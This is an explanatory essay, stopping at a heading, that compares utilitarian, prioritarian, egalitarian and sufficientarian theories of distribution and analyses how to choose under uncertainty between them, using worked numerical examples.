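# Acting under uncertainty between utilitarian, prioritarian, egalitarian and sufficientarian theories of distribution

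## What do the four theories say, and what does it mean to be unsure between them?

Theories of distribution are views about how the well-being of different people combines to make one outcome better than another. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have developed four main families. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being and prefer the larger total. Prioritarians also add, but they give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians hold that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse, and sufficientarians want to bring everyone up to a level that counts as enough.

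People who have to divide benefits often find more than one of these views partly convincing. A health authority may have to choose between a large improvement for patients who are fairly well and a smaller one for patients who are very ill. Its members may know exactly what each option would achieve and still not know how much extra weight to give the very ill. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Most proposals for dealing with it use numbers, or at least rankings, so each theory has to be stated more exactly than its slogan states it.

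All four families need a measure of well-being, which is a number for how well a person's whole life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Equal differences on the scale stand for equal benefits. In Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture that set off much of the modern debate, someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The numbers therefore cannot stand for money, because an extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians already favour the poor for that reason, so the families start to disagree only once the numbers include every such effect.

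Parfit also sets aside desert and prior entitlement by assuming that nobody in his examples has a special claim to be better off than anybody else. We make that assumption below, and we also assume that the same people exist whichever option the decision-maker takes.

### The formulas and the reasons behind them

Let an outcome contain *N* people with well-being levels *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. A utilitarian scores it by the plain sum:

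U = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

On this view, only the size of a benefit matters, whoever receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the economist John Harsanyi's argument for the formula. If you had an equal chance of being any of the *N* people, your expected well-being would be U divided by *N*, so if you cared only about your expected well-being, you would rank outcomes exactly as a utilitarian does. Critics reply that a person in that position could reasonably be cautious and give more weight to the bad lives, or that the thought experiment is the wrong way to justify a ranking.

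A prioritarian transforms each person's level before adding:

P = g(*w*₁) + g(*w*₂) + … + g(*w*ₙ)

The transformation function g is strictly increasing, so more well-being always counts for something, and strictly concave, so each further unit counts for less than the one before. If g is the square root, a person at level 4 needs 5 more units of well-being to add 1 to the sum, and a person at level 64 needs 17. Parfit explains the motive by analogy with people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a badly off person is urgent because of that person's own level, and would be as urgent if nobody were better off.

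Each concave function gives a different prioritarian theory, and Parfit concedes that the view does not settle how much priority the worse off should have. The philosopher John Broome has raised the more basic doubt that anyone could relabel the transformed numbers as "well-being" and add them up, which would make the prioritarian a utilitarian with an unusual measure. The usual answer is that a measure of well-being must be plausible independently of the moral theory it is used with. Anyone unsure between utilitarianism and prioritarianism has to accept something like this answer, because otherwise the two theories do not differ.

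Telic egalitarians, in Parfit's terminology, believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Larry Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, bases this belief on the unfairness of some doing worse than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, inequality is bad even if it causes no envy, conflict or other effects. Parfit tests this by imagining a world where half the people are at 100, half are at 200, and neither half has heard of the other. Someone who would prefer everyone to be at 140 because of the inequality cannot appeal to its effects, since the two halves have no contact.

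Nobody sensible cares about equality alone, since that would mean indifference between everyone flourishing and everyone suffering to the same degree. Temkin says that any reasonable egalitarian will be a pluralist, and Parfit describes the pluralist as someone who values both equality and the sum of benefits. One simple formula for that position is:

E = U − (λ / *N*) × (the sum of the gaps between every pair of people)

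The number λ is the penalty for inequality. Economists have many other measures of inequality, and Temkin himself distinguishes several aspects of it that can diverge, so this is one pluralist theory among many. It does fit Parfit's expectation that most pluralists would give up perfect equality for a large gain in well-being that brings a tiny inequality, but not for a tiny gain that brings a large one. He compares everyone at 150 with two unequal states, one with half the people at 199 and half at 200, and the other with half at 101 and half at 200. If each half is treated as one person and λ is 1, the scores are 300, 398.5 and 251.5, so perfect equality ranks second.

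A sufficientarian picks a threshold T and looks at how far people fall below it. Someone at or above T has no shortfall, and someone below it has a shortfall of T − *w*. The simplest version of the theory prefers the outcome with the smallest total shortfall:

S = −(the sum of everyone's shortfalls below T)

Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its modern form in 1987. According to Temkin, Frankfurt argued that economic equality does not matter in itself and that what matters is for everyone to have enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp applied the idea to well-being rather than money. He sets the threshold at the point where he thinks an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion for a person because that person's life is good enough. His best-known case is a choice between giving fine wine to 10 rich people, which would raise their well-being from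 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, which would raise theirs from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks it absurd to favour the 10, and concludes that at such levels being worse off gives a person no priority. Temkin suspects that readers who agree are thinking of money and have forgotten that the rich in the example have worse lives than the super-rich.

Crisp's own principle is stronger than the total-shortfall formula. It gives benefits below the threshold absolute priority over benefits above it, and below the threshold it favours the worse off. The formula counts a unit of shortfall the same whoever suffers it, and is much easier to compare with the other three theories.

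### Nagel's two children

Parfit opens his lecture with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Choosing the suburb over the city would therefore leave the healthy child 5 units better off and the disabled child 1 unit worse off.

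A utilitarian chooses the suburb, where total wellbeing is 34, against 30 in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, although he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this. Whether a prioritarian chooses the city depends on g, although philosophers often cite the case as one where prioritarians do. The suburb is better if g is the square root (8.00 against 7.63) or the logarithm. The city is better, but only slightly (−0.150 against −0.151), if g gives more priority to the worse off, as g(*w*) = −1/*w* does. A pluralist egalitarian using the formula above chooses the city if the penalty λ is greater than 4/3. A sufficientarian chooses the city if the threshold is between 9 and 21, and the suburb if it is higher, because the children's combined shortfall is then smaller in the suburb.

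So the name of a theory does not always determine the choice. Someone unsure between utilitarianism and prioritarianism may be unsure between utilitarianism and a range of prioritarian functions, some of which give the same answer as utilitarianism in the case being considered.

### Four conditions

Welfare economists compare rankings by checking them against general conditions, and four of these will matter repeatedly.

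Under the Pareto principle, an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Utilitarians and prioritarians always respect this principle. The total-shortfall formula does not, since a gain to someone already above the threshold leaves the score unchanged. The egalitarian formula respects it only if the penalty is small enough. If the best off of three people gains one unit, the total rises by 1, but two gaps widen by 1 each, which subtracts 2λ/3 from the score. If λ is above 1.5, the score falls even though nobody is worse off. Critics raise a related complaint, the levelling-down objection, even against egalitarians who set the penalty low.

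The Pigou–Dalton condition counts a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person as an improvement if the worse-off person gains exactly what the other loses, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Crisp's opening example, which compares one group at 10 and another at 90 with both at 50, fits this condition. Utilitarians are indifferent between the two outcomes, while prioritarians and egalitarians prefer 50 and 50. Under the total-shortfall formula, such a transfer improves the score if one person starts below the threshold and the other starts above it, but changes nothing if both stay below or both stay above.

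Separability is the condition that people unaffected by a choice do not influence how its options are ranked. Egalitarian formulas violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism gives an example with weights of 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle and 1 for the best off. These weights are equivalent to the egalitarian formula for three people when λ is 0.75. One option puts Able at 50 and Baker at 100, and the other puts them at 54 and 90. The choice does not affect a third person, Rick. The second option scores higher than the first if Rick is at 70, by 392 to 390, but lower if he is at 10, by 228 to 230.

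Parfit found this kind of dependence hard to accept, and wrote elsewhere that research into ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Temkin is not troubled by it. He imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. He thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more to do this if those inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though their own level and gain are the same in both cases.

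Continuity requires that very small changes in people's levels never overturn a clear ranking. All four formulas satisfy it, but leximin and strict sufficientarianism do not. Leximin compares the worst off first, then the second worst off, and so on. Strict sufficientarianism puts any gain below the threshold ahead of every gain above it.

| Theory | Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
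|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pluralist egalitarianism (formula E) | Only with a small penalty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficientarianism (total shortfall) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Prioritarianism is the only theory in the table that meets all four conditions. More generally, any ranking that depends impartially on well-being alone and meets all four must be prioritarian for some g. This is a strong point in its favour for those who accept the conditions, but a utilitarian has no reason to accept Pigou–Dalton, and an egalitarian has no reason to accept separability.

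A second theorem shows that any impartial ranking that meets Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and continuity can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. This includes every prioritarian ranking. An egalitarian with the right inequality measure could therefore agree with a prioritarian about every choice between known outcomes, but for different reasons.

### Three people, three options

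This report uses one example to compare methods of choosing under moral uncertainty. A decision-maker chooses one of three options, and the choice determines the level each of three people ends up at. In this example, the prioritarian theory uses the square root, the egalitarian theory has λ = 3, and the sufficientarian theory has a threshold of 49. With three people and λ = 3, formula E reduces to the total minus the sum of the pairwise gaps.

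| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Second person | 64 | 49 | 36 |
| Third person | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Utilitarian total | **168** | 149 | 108 |
| Prioritarian sum | 20 | **21** | 18 |
| Egalitarian score | −24 | 93 | **108** |
| Total shortfall (lower is better) | 45 | **13** | 39 |

In option A the square roots are 10, 8 and 2, which gives the prioritarian sum of 20. The gaps in A are 36, 96 and 60, which add up to 192. Subtracting 192 from A's total of 168 gives the egalitarian score of −24. Only the third person in A falls below 49, by 45 units. The other columns work the same way. The utilitarian chooses A, the prioritarian and the sufficientarian choose B, and the egalitarian chooses C.

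Option C is worse than B for two people and better for nobody, so only someone who rejects the Pareto principle can prefer it. The egalitarian in the example does reject it, because a penalty of 3 is well above 1.5. In effect, this egalitarian counts the worst-off person's level three times and the middle person's once, and subtracts the best-off person's. Egalitarians with a penalty λ between about 0.4 and 2.2 choose B, and those with a lower λ choose A, as the utilitarian does. Prioritarians also differ among themselves. With g(*w*) = *w*^0.9, which is close to no transformation, the sums for A and B are about 109 and 101, so A wins.

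### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about theories

Most of decision theory deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a drug works or how many people will fall ill. The standard advice is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding these up for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90. Jill should prescribe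 A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs.

A person can know all the relevant facts and still be morally uncertain. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman with £20 who knows exactly how many children it would protect against malaria, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In the three-person example, everyone's level of well-being under each option is known, and only the choice of formula is uncertain. Because the outcomes are known, the example also avoids a separate dispute among prioritarians over whether g should apply to the well-being a person can expect or to the well-being that person ends up with.

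The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, with variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on that person's evidence about the facts, but not on the person's doubts about the principles. On this view, if prioritarianism is true, you should choose B, whatever you believe about prioritarianism. But nobody can look up the true theory, so a decision-maker who wants to act conscientiously needs some way to proceed without it.

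A simple way to act under this uncertainty is to follow the theory you find most probable. This ignores how serious each possible wrong would be. It seems better to accept a 51 per cent chance of doing something slightly wrong than a 49 per cent chance of committing an atrocity, but following the most probable theory can lead you to do the opposite.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, takes the stakes into account by treating moral theories much as Jill treats the possible effects of her drugs. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for an option. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, between 0 and 1. MEC recommends the option with the highest value of

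EC(option) = *c*₁ × CW₁(option) + *c*₂ × CW₂(option) + …

where *c*₁ is the credence in the first theory, CW₁ is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory, and so on through all the theories the person takes seriously. For theories of distribution the natural simplification is to let an option's choiceworthiness be the score of its outcome. It is a simplification, because a prioritarian may also believe in rights or promises that limit the pursuit of better outcomes.

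Suppose someone divides their credence equally between the utilitarian and egalitarian theories in the example and averages the scores as they stand. Option A gets (168 − 24) / 2 = 72, B gets 121 and C gets 108. MEC recommends B, which neither theory ranks first. This resembles Jill's choice of drug A because B is fairly good on both theories, while option A is terrible on the egalitarian theory and C is poor on the utilitarian one.

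That calculation treats one point of egalitarian score as equal in importance to one point of utilitarian score. This is an assumption even though both scores are in units of well-being. It is easier to notice with the prioritarian score, because a sum of square roots is not in units of well-being. MacAskill and colleagues explain the general point with a distinction from measurement theory. If a theory settles only how differences between options compare with each other, its numbers form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, with no fixed unit or zero. The prioritarian could score the three options 20, 21 and 18, or 200, 210 and 180, and mean the same thing.

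MEC does not treat the two reports as the same. Let *p* be the credence in utilitarianism and 1 − *p* the credence in prioritarianism, and let *k* be the exchange rate, the number of utilitarian units that one prioritarian unit counts for. The utilitarian prefers A to B by 19 and the prioritarian prefers B to A by 1, so

EC(A) − EC(B) = 19*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

The choice of zero doesn't affect which option MEC recommends, because it adds the same amount to every option, but the choice of unit can. At equal credences, MEC recommends A if *k* is below 19 and B if it is above. If *k* is 1, a person would need to be more than 95 per cent confident in prioritarianism for MEC to recommend B, while if *k* is 100, a credence of 16 per cent would be enough. Neither formula contains a value for *k*, so a decision-maker has to either find one elsewhere or use methods based on rankings or bargaining instead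 of MEC, such as voting over theories or a moral parliament.

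## What results from averaging a utilitarian and a prioritarian valuation?

If a person divides their credence between utilitarianism and prioritarianism and follows MEC, they rank distributions exactly as some prioritarian would. We will call such a person a hedger. A hedger gives the worse off less priority than their original prioritarian theory does, and how much priority they give depends on both their credences and the exchange rate *k*.

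### Why the mixture is prioritarian

With *p* as the credence in utilitarianism and *k* as the exchange rate, as before, the expected choiceworthiness of an outcome is

EC = *p* × (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) + (1 − *p*) × *k* × (g(*w*₁) + … + g(*w*ₙ))

Both theories add up a number for each person, so we can group the terms by person instead of by theory. Someone at level *w* contributes

h(*w*) = *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *k* × g(*w*)

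and EC is the sum of these contributions. This is a prioritarian score if h is strictly increasing and strictly concave.

Suppose that *p* is between 0 and 1 and that *k* is positive. If *w* rises, both parts of h rise, so h is strictly increasing. For concavity, we can use the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*. Take any two different levels, *w* and *w*\*, and any fraction α between 0 and 1. A function g is strictly concave if

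g(α*w* + (1 − α)*w*\*) > αg(*w*) + (1 − α)g(*w*\*)

In words, the function's value at the average of two levels is higher than the average of its values at those levels. For the utilitarian part of h, the two sides are equal because its graph is a straight line. For the prioritarian part, the left side is larger, and multiplying by the positive number (1 − *p*)*k* preserves the inequality. Adding an equality to a strict inequality gives another strict inequality, so h is strictly concave.

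The hedger therefore meets all four conditions that prioritarians meet, even with only a tiny credence in prioritarianism. For example, suppose two people could be at 4 and 100 or at 52 each. The total is 104 either way, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and the prioritarian's preference for 52 each decides the matter even for someone 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism. The exchange rate starts to matter when helping the worse off lowers the total.

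### How much priority the hedger gives

The slope of h at a given level shows how much a small benefit counts for someone at that level. If g is the square root and *p* is 0.5, the slope is proportional to

1 + *k* / (2√*w*)

The 1 comes from utilitarianism and the other term from prioritarianism. If *k* is 20, a small benefit has a weight of 6 at level 4 and 2 at level 100, so it counts 3 times as much for the worse-off person. If *k* is 4, the weights are 2 and 1.2, and the ratio is about 1.7. For someone certain of the prioritarian theory, the ratio would be 5.

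| A benefit at level 4 compared with one at | Prioritarian | Hedger, *k* = 20 | Hedger, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 25 | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Level 100 | 5 times | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Level 10,000 | 50 times | 5.5 times | 1.96 times |

In the bottom row, the ratio in the first column has no upper limit, because the prioritarian's weight falls towards zero as people become better off. The hedger's weight never falls below the part that comes from utilitarianism, so its ratio is limited. At *k* = 20, a small benefit at level 4 can count at most 6 times as much as the same benefit to someone else, however well off they are. At *k* = 4, the limit is 2.

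In the three-person example, the hedger with equal credences switches from A to B when *k* passes 19. At *k* = 20, A, B and C have expected choiceworthiness of 284, 284.5 and 234, so the hedger narrowly chooses B. At *k* = 4, the values are 124, 116.5 and 90, so the hedger chooses A. Both hedgers have prioritarian rankings, but the one with *k* = 4 makes the same choice here as a utilitarian.

### When the degree of priority is uncertain

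Many people are confident that the worse off should have some priority but unsure how much. One widely used family of transformation functions takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson. It has a single parameter, γ, and gives a small benefit at level *w* a weight of

1 / *w*^γ

for positive levels of well-being. Utilitarianism corresponds to γ = 0, the square root to γ = ½ and the function −1/*w* to γ = 2. If one person's level is a quarter of another's, a small benefit to the first counts 4^γ times as much. That is 2 times if γ is ½ and 16 times if γ is 2, whether the two people are at 1 and 4 or at 400 and 1,600.

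Now suppose someone divides their credence equally between γ = ½ and γ = 2. They also need an exchange rate between these two theories, so let both give the same weight to a benefit at level 25. The table shows, for each pair, how many times as much a small benefit counts if it goes to the worse-off person rather than the better-off one.

| Levels compared | γ = ½ | γ = 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
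| 1 and 4 | 2 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 25 and 100 | 2 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 400 and 1,600 | 2 | 16 | 2.03 |

The mixture gives nearly as much priority as the stronger theory among the badly off, but hardly more than the weaker theory among the well off. This is because the stronger theory's weights, with γ at 2, fall much faster as the level rises. If we set both theories' weights to 1 at level 25, the stronger theory's weight at level 1 is 625, against 5 for the weaker theory. At level 400 it is about 0.004, against 0.25. The stronger theory therefore supplies almost all of the mixture's weight at low levels and almost none at high levels.

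The same holds for any set of Atkinson rules. At each level of well-being, the mixture's degree of priority is an average of the theories' γ parameters, weighted by each theory's share of the total weight at that level. This average approaches the largest γ as well-being falls towards zero, and the smallest as well-being rises. A different exchange rate changes the level at which the theories carry equal weight, but not this pattern.

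The mixture is prioritarian, because the earlier proof also works with two concave functions. But it is not an Atkinson rule, since an Atkinson rule would have the same number in every row of the table. This matters for committees that compromise by averaging their members' preferred values of γ. The average of ½ and 2 is 1.25, which implies a ratio of about 5.7 at every level. MEC gives much more priority than that among the very badly off and much less among the well off.

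A mixture of Atkinson rules gives the worse off more priority when everyone's level of welfare falls by the same proportion. Some people would want the opposite. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops rankings in which concern for the worst off depends on the overall level of welfare. The planner scores each distribution by the lowest weighted average that a set of permitted weights allows, so a larger set means more concern for the worst off. In the version meant for triage, the set is smaller when overall welfare is low, which makes the planner more utilitarian in a disaster. Uncertainty about γ will not produce this result, so someone who thinks triage should be more utilitarian needs a different theory.

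### The prioritarian score must be a sum

The proof depends on the prioritarian's choiceworthiness being a sum with one term for each person, and some ways of favouring the worse off do not have this form. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers planners who look only at the well-being of the person at a chosen point in the distribution, who in the limiting case is the worst-off person. Suppose someone gives equal credence to that limiting theory and to utilitarianism, with *k* = 3, and faces the earlier choice between 50 and 100 or 54 and 90 for Able and Baker. The choice does not affect Rick. If he is at 70, the second option scores higher, 188 to 185, but if he is at 10, the first scores higher, 95 to 92. The mixture therefore violates separability, so it is not prioritarian.

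A prioritarian about known outcomes does not have to measure choiceworthiness by the sum, because any increasing function of the sum ranks those outcomes in the same way. The choice of function matters when the theory ranks gambles or when MEC averages it with another theory, because both depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) discusses a case from Toby Ord that gives prioritarians a reason to consider other functions. A gamble leaves two people at 4 each if a coin lands heads and at 100 each if it lands tails. The alternative leaves one person at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expected level of 52 and guarantees equality. But the expected sum of the square roots of their levels is 12 for the gamble and 13 for the alternative, so a prioritarian who maximizes that sum chooses the alternative,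 which is unequal and gives each person a lower expected level.

A hedger with equal credences can make the same choice. The gamble is better by 19 units of expected total well-being and worse by 1 prioritarian unit, so the hedger rejects it if *k* is above 19. Alexandrie shows that prioritarians can avoid this result without changing their ranking of known outcomes by using a different increasing function of the prioritarian sum, such as the equally distributed equivalent. But averaging that function with total well-being need not produce a prioritarian ranking, because the average is no longer a sum over people.

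The proof also does not cover leximin. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, counts leximin as prioritarian because it meets the Pigou–Dalton condition and separability, but no numerical score represents it, so it cannot be averaged with a utilitarian valuation.

### Are there two theories to be unsure between?

Everything so far assumes that utilitarianism and prioritarianism are different theories, which Broome's doubt about relabelling the transformed numbers calls into question. A prioritarian who uses the square root describes a gain from 4 to 9 as smaller than one from 64 to 81 but equally important. A utilitarian who measured well-being by the square roots would describe the two gains as equal in size. If nothing else determines the size of a gain, the hedger's uncertainty is really about how to measure well-being, and h is a third measure that a utilitarian could use.

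A theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 strengthens the doubt. As Broome presents it, the theorem has three premises. The first two are that, when results are uncertain, both what is better for each person and what is better overall follow the axioms of expected utility theory. The third is a version of the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects, on which a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, and two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for each person. It follows that overall value is the sum of people's utilities, where each person's utility function represents how good risky prospects are for that person.

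Sums are separable, so anyone who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem and also values equality of well-being must be a prioritarian, with each person's utility a concave function of their well-being. But if utility is the measure of well-being, the same sum is the utilitarian formula, as Harsanyi concluded. According to Broome, the theorem reduces the dispute between utilitarianism and prioritarianism to a question about how to measure well-being.

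There is some reason to measure a person's good by utility. If a middling result for certain is better for someone than an even chance of a good or a bad one, we might infer that the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Broome considers this argument weak on its own, because risk might be bad in itself. Suppose the goodness of a day depends on how many hours someone spends thinking about philosophy. One hour for certain could still be better than an even chance of two hours or none, although the possible gain and loss are both one hour. Broome thinks the theorem makes the argument much stronger, because the same utilities also determine how to weigh one person's gains against another's.

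Prioritarians can still give the usual answer that nobody should accept a measure that is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism, "rigged" to fit a moral ranking. Replacing each level with its square root changes the claimed sizes of people's gains, and we can ask whether the new claims are true. If a life really improves more from 64 to 81 than from 4 to 9, the two theories disagree about which gain to provide.

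We think this reply succeeds, but prioritarians must then say what their measure of well-being is. Some have chosen von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which represents a ranking of gambles. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that the resulting theory is separate from prioritarianism about quantities of well-being, and that the intuition in favour of helping the worse off does not support it. David McCarthy defines the priority view in terms of risk, without any such measure, but concludes that it fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

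A hedger therefore has to choose a measure before *p* and *k* mean anything. If the measure is utility in Harsanyi's sense, the hedger also has to reject one of the three premises, because together they rule out giving priority to the worse off. In Ord's case, the hedger with *k* = 20 rejects the third premise by turning down a gamble that gives both people a higher expected level.

### Acting like a prioritarian

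Once the measure is fixed, a hedger and a committed prioritarian whose transformation function is h make the same choices between known distributions, but their beliefs differ. The committed prioritarian thinks h correctly describes how much benefits matter. The hedger may give h no credence, and instead divide their credence between the plain sum and the sum of square roots.

The hedger acts like a prioritarian for the time being but isn't convinced of prioritarianism, so an argument may change how they weigh benefits. Suppose that the hedger with *k* = 20 hears a good argument for utilitarianism and raises their credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9. A benefit at level 4 then counts 1.4 times as much as one at level 100, down from 3 times. The committed prioritarian may hear the same argument, remain convinced and change nothing.

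The result gives some practical support to prioritarian formulas, because an authority that cannot decide between the two theories still needs a ranking, and it will get a prioritarian one if it uses MEC with additive scores. But this is not evidence that prioritarianism is true. Someone with no credence in prioritarianism still gets a utilitarian ranking. The mixture is prioritarian because utilitarianism gives the worse off no extra weight, so averaging it with a theory that does still leaves them with some. If a person also gave credence to a theory that favours the better off, the two departures from utilitarianism could cancel out. Hardly anyone believes such a theory, but averaging does not justify that disbelief.

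A utilitarian can also object that the hedger's ranking depends mostly on the choice of *k*. Credences and the exchange rate affect the ranking only through (1 − *p*)*k* / *p*. Someone with equal credences and *k* = 20 therefore ranks distributions the same way as someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and uses *k* = 180. At equal credences, a person who wants a benefit at level 4 to count twice as much as one at level 100 can set *k* at about 6.7, and a person who wants it to count 4 times as much can set *k* at 60. Without an independent reason for one value of *k*, the disagreement about how much priority to give the worse off becomes a disagreement about the exchange rate. Such a reason is hard to find. One could match the two theories on the value of saving one more life, but MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives different exchange rates for people of different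 ages.

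## Is there a correct exchange rate between the theories?

MacAskill and colleagues ask whether prioritarians care more about the worse off than utilitarians do, or less about the better off. The choice of *k* depends on the answer. Prioritarians' ranking of outcomes is the same either way, because it depends only on the relative sizes of their weights.

The exchange rate can change what a hedger does. If g is the square root, the prioritarian weight on a small benefit, *k* / (2√*w*), equals the utilitarian weight of 1 at level *k*²/4. If *k* is 20, the weights are equal at level 100. Nobody in the three-person example is above that level, so the prioritarian adds concern and takes none away. If *k* is 4, the weights are equal at level 4. Nobody in the example is below that level, so the prioritarian only takes concern away. At equal credences, a hedger chooses B if they think of prioritarianism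 as adding concern in this way, and A if they think of it as taking concern away.

### The argument that no rate is correct

Sceptics think that neither description is the right one, because the two theories have no unit in common. The most general argument for this view, which MacAskill and colleagues credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, runs as follows:

1. The size of a difference in choiceworthiness comes from how a theory ranks gambles. The difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C if B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C.
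2. A theory that ranks all gambles in line with the axioms of expected utility theory fixes its numbers only up to a change of unit and zero.
3. There is nothing more to a theory's choiceworthiness than this ranking.
4. So nothing makes a unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another. MEC needs such a fact, and without it recommends nothing.

Some philosophers, among them James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, hold that values are never comparable across theories. Hedden may agree, and Broome thinks they are almost never comparable. Both point to average and total utilitarianism, which seem to have no acceptable common unit even though they are closely related. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are just as closely related, so if no rate holds between them, a rate between less similar theories seems unlikely.

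In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins separates two worries. The first is that theories may have different conceptions of choiceworthiness, so that comparing amounts of it makes no sense. The second is that even if they share a conception, their scales have no common unit. Makins illustrates the second with someone who is certain that prioritarianism is right for distributing scarce healthcare but unsure about the exact weights. The person divided between γ = ½ and γ = 2 was in this position, and had to assume that both theories gave the same weight to a benefit at level 25.

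MacAskill and colleagues reply that the general argument, if sound, would make even comparisons that seem obvious meaningless. For example, one version of utilitarianism counts only human welfare, while another also counts the welfare of animals. Someone unsure which is right would naturally suppose that saving a human life is equally important on both views. They conclude that a theory includes more than its ranking of gambles, but they then have to explain what else it includes.

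### My Favourite Theory

Gustafsson and Torpman accept the sceptical conclusion and defend My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory you find most probable. This rule needs no exchange rate. Under it, someone who is 51 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 49 per cent confident in prioritarianism chooses A in the three-person example.

A sceptic does not have to accept the earlier complaint that this rule ignores the stakes, because saying that more is at stake on one theory than on another already compares the theories. Two other objections do not depend on such a comparison.

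The rule's recommendation depends on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 40 per cent in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in each of six prioritarian theories, all with γ at ½ or higher. All six favour B, so this person is 60 per cent confident that B is best, but the rule recommends A. Counting the six as one theory would make the rule recommend B, but it would leave the person without a definite ranking to follow, because the six disagree in other cases.

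Gustafsson himself later raised the other objection. In *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022), he argues that the rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any credence in. Something like this can happen when a person's credences shift. For example, someone might have 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism on Monday and 49 per cent on Tuesday, with the rest in prioritarianism, and be able to accept or refuse one change on each day.

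| | Utilitarian value | Prioritarian value |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: one person rises from 64 to 81, another falls from 16 to 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Tuesday: one person rises from 4 to 16, another falls from 100 to 81 | −7 | +1 |
| Both changes | −5 | −1 |

Under My Favourite Theory, this person should accept both changes, although refusing both would have been better according to both theories. Someone who followed MEC with a constant exchange rate would not accept both, because they would accept Monday's change only if *k* were below about 1.04 and Tuesday's only if *k* were above about 6.7. This is a reason to keep to one exchange rate, but it does not favour any particular rate. Gustafsson extends the objection to other methods that avoid comparisons between theories, including the Borda rule, which scores options by their rank.

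### Annie and Betty

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for options on which the theories agree. In Sepielli's version, if two theories give the same ratio between two differences in value, we can treat each difference as the same size in both theories, which fixes the exchange rate.

MacAskill and colleagues test this proposal on a case in which a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. They measure well-being in years lived and use the square root for g. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both women rather than only Annie adds exactly as much value as saving Annie rather than nobody. The proposal therefore implies that saving one life is worth the same on both theories.

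If the women are 16, saving one takes her from 16 to 25. That is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so *k* is 9. If they are 64, saving one takes her from 64 to 73. That is still worth 9 on the utilitarian theory, but √73 − √64, or about 0.544, on the prioritarian theory, so *k* is about 16.5. (The book rounds 0.544 to 0.5 and gets 18.) The theories are the same in both cases, so they cannot have both exchange rates.

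The inconsistency can affect decisions. Someone with 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 60 per cent in prioritarianism would choose A in the three-person example at the rate for 16-year-olds and B at the rate for 64-year-olds. Nor are these the only two candidates. For nine more years from age *a*, the proposal gives

*k* = √*a* + √(*a* + 9)

which rises without limit as *a* increases. The theories agree on the ratio at every age, because both count saving two identical people as twice as good as saving one, so the agreement cannot tell us which age to use. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal because of this problem.

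### Shared values

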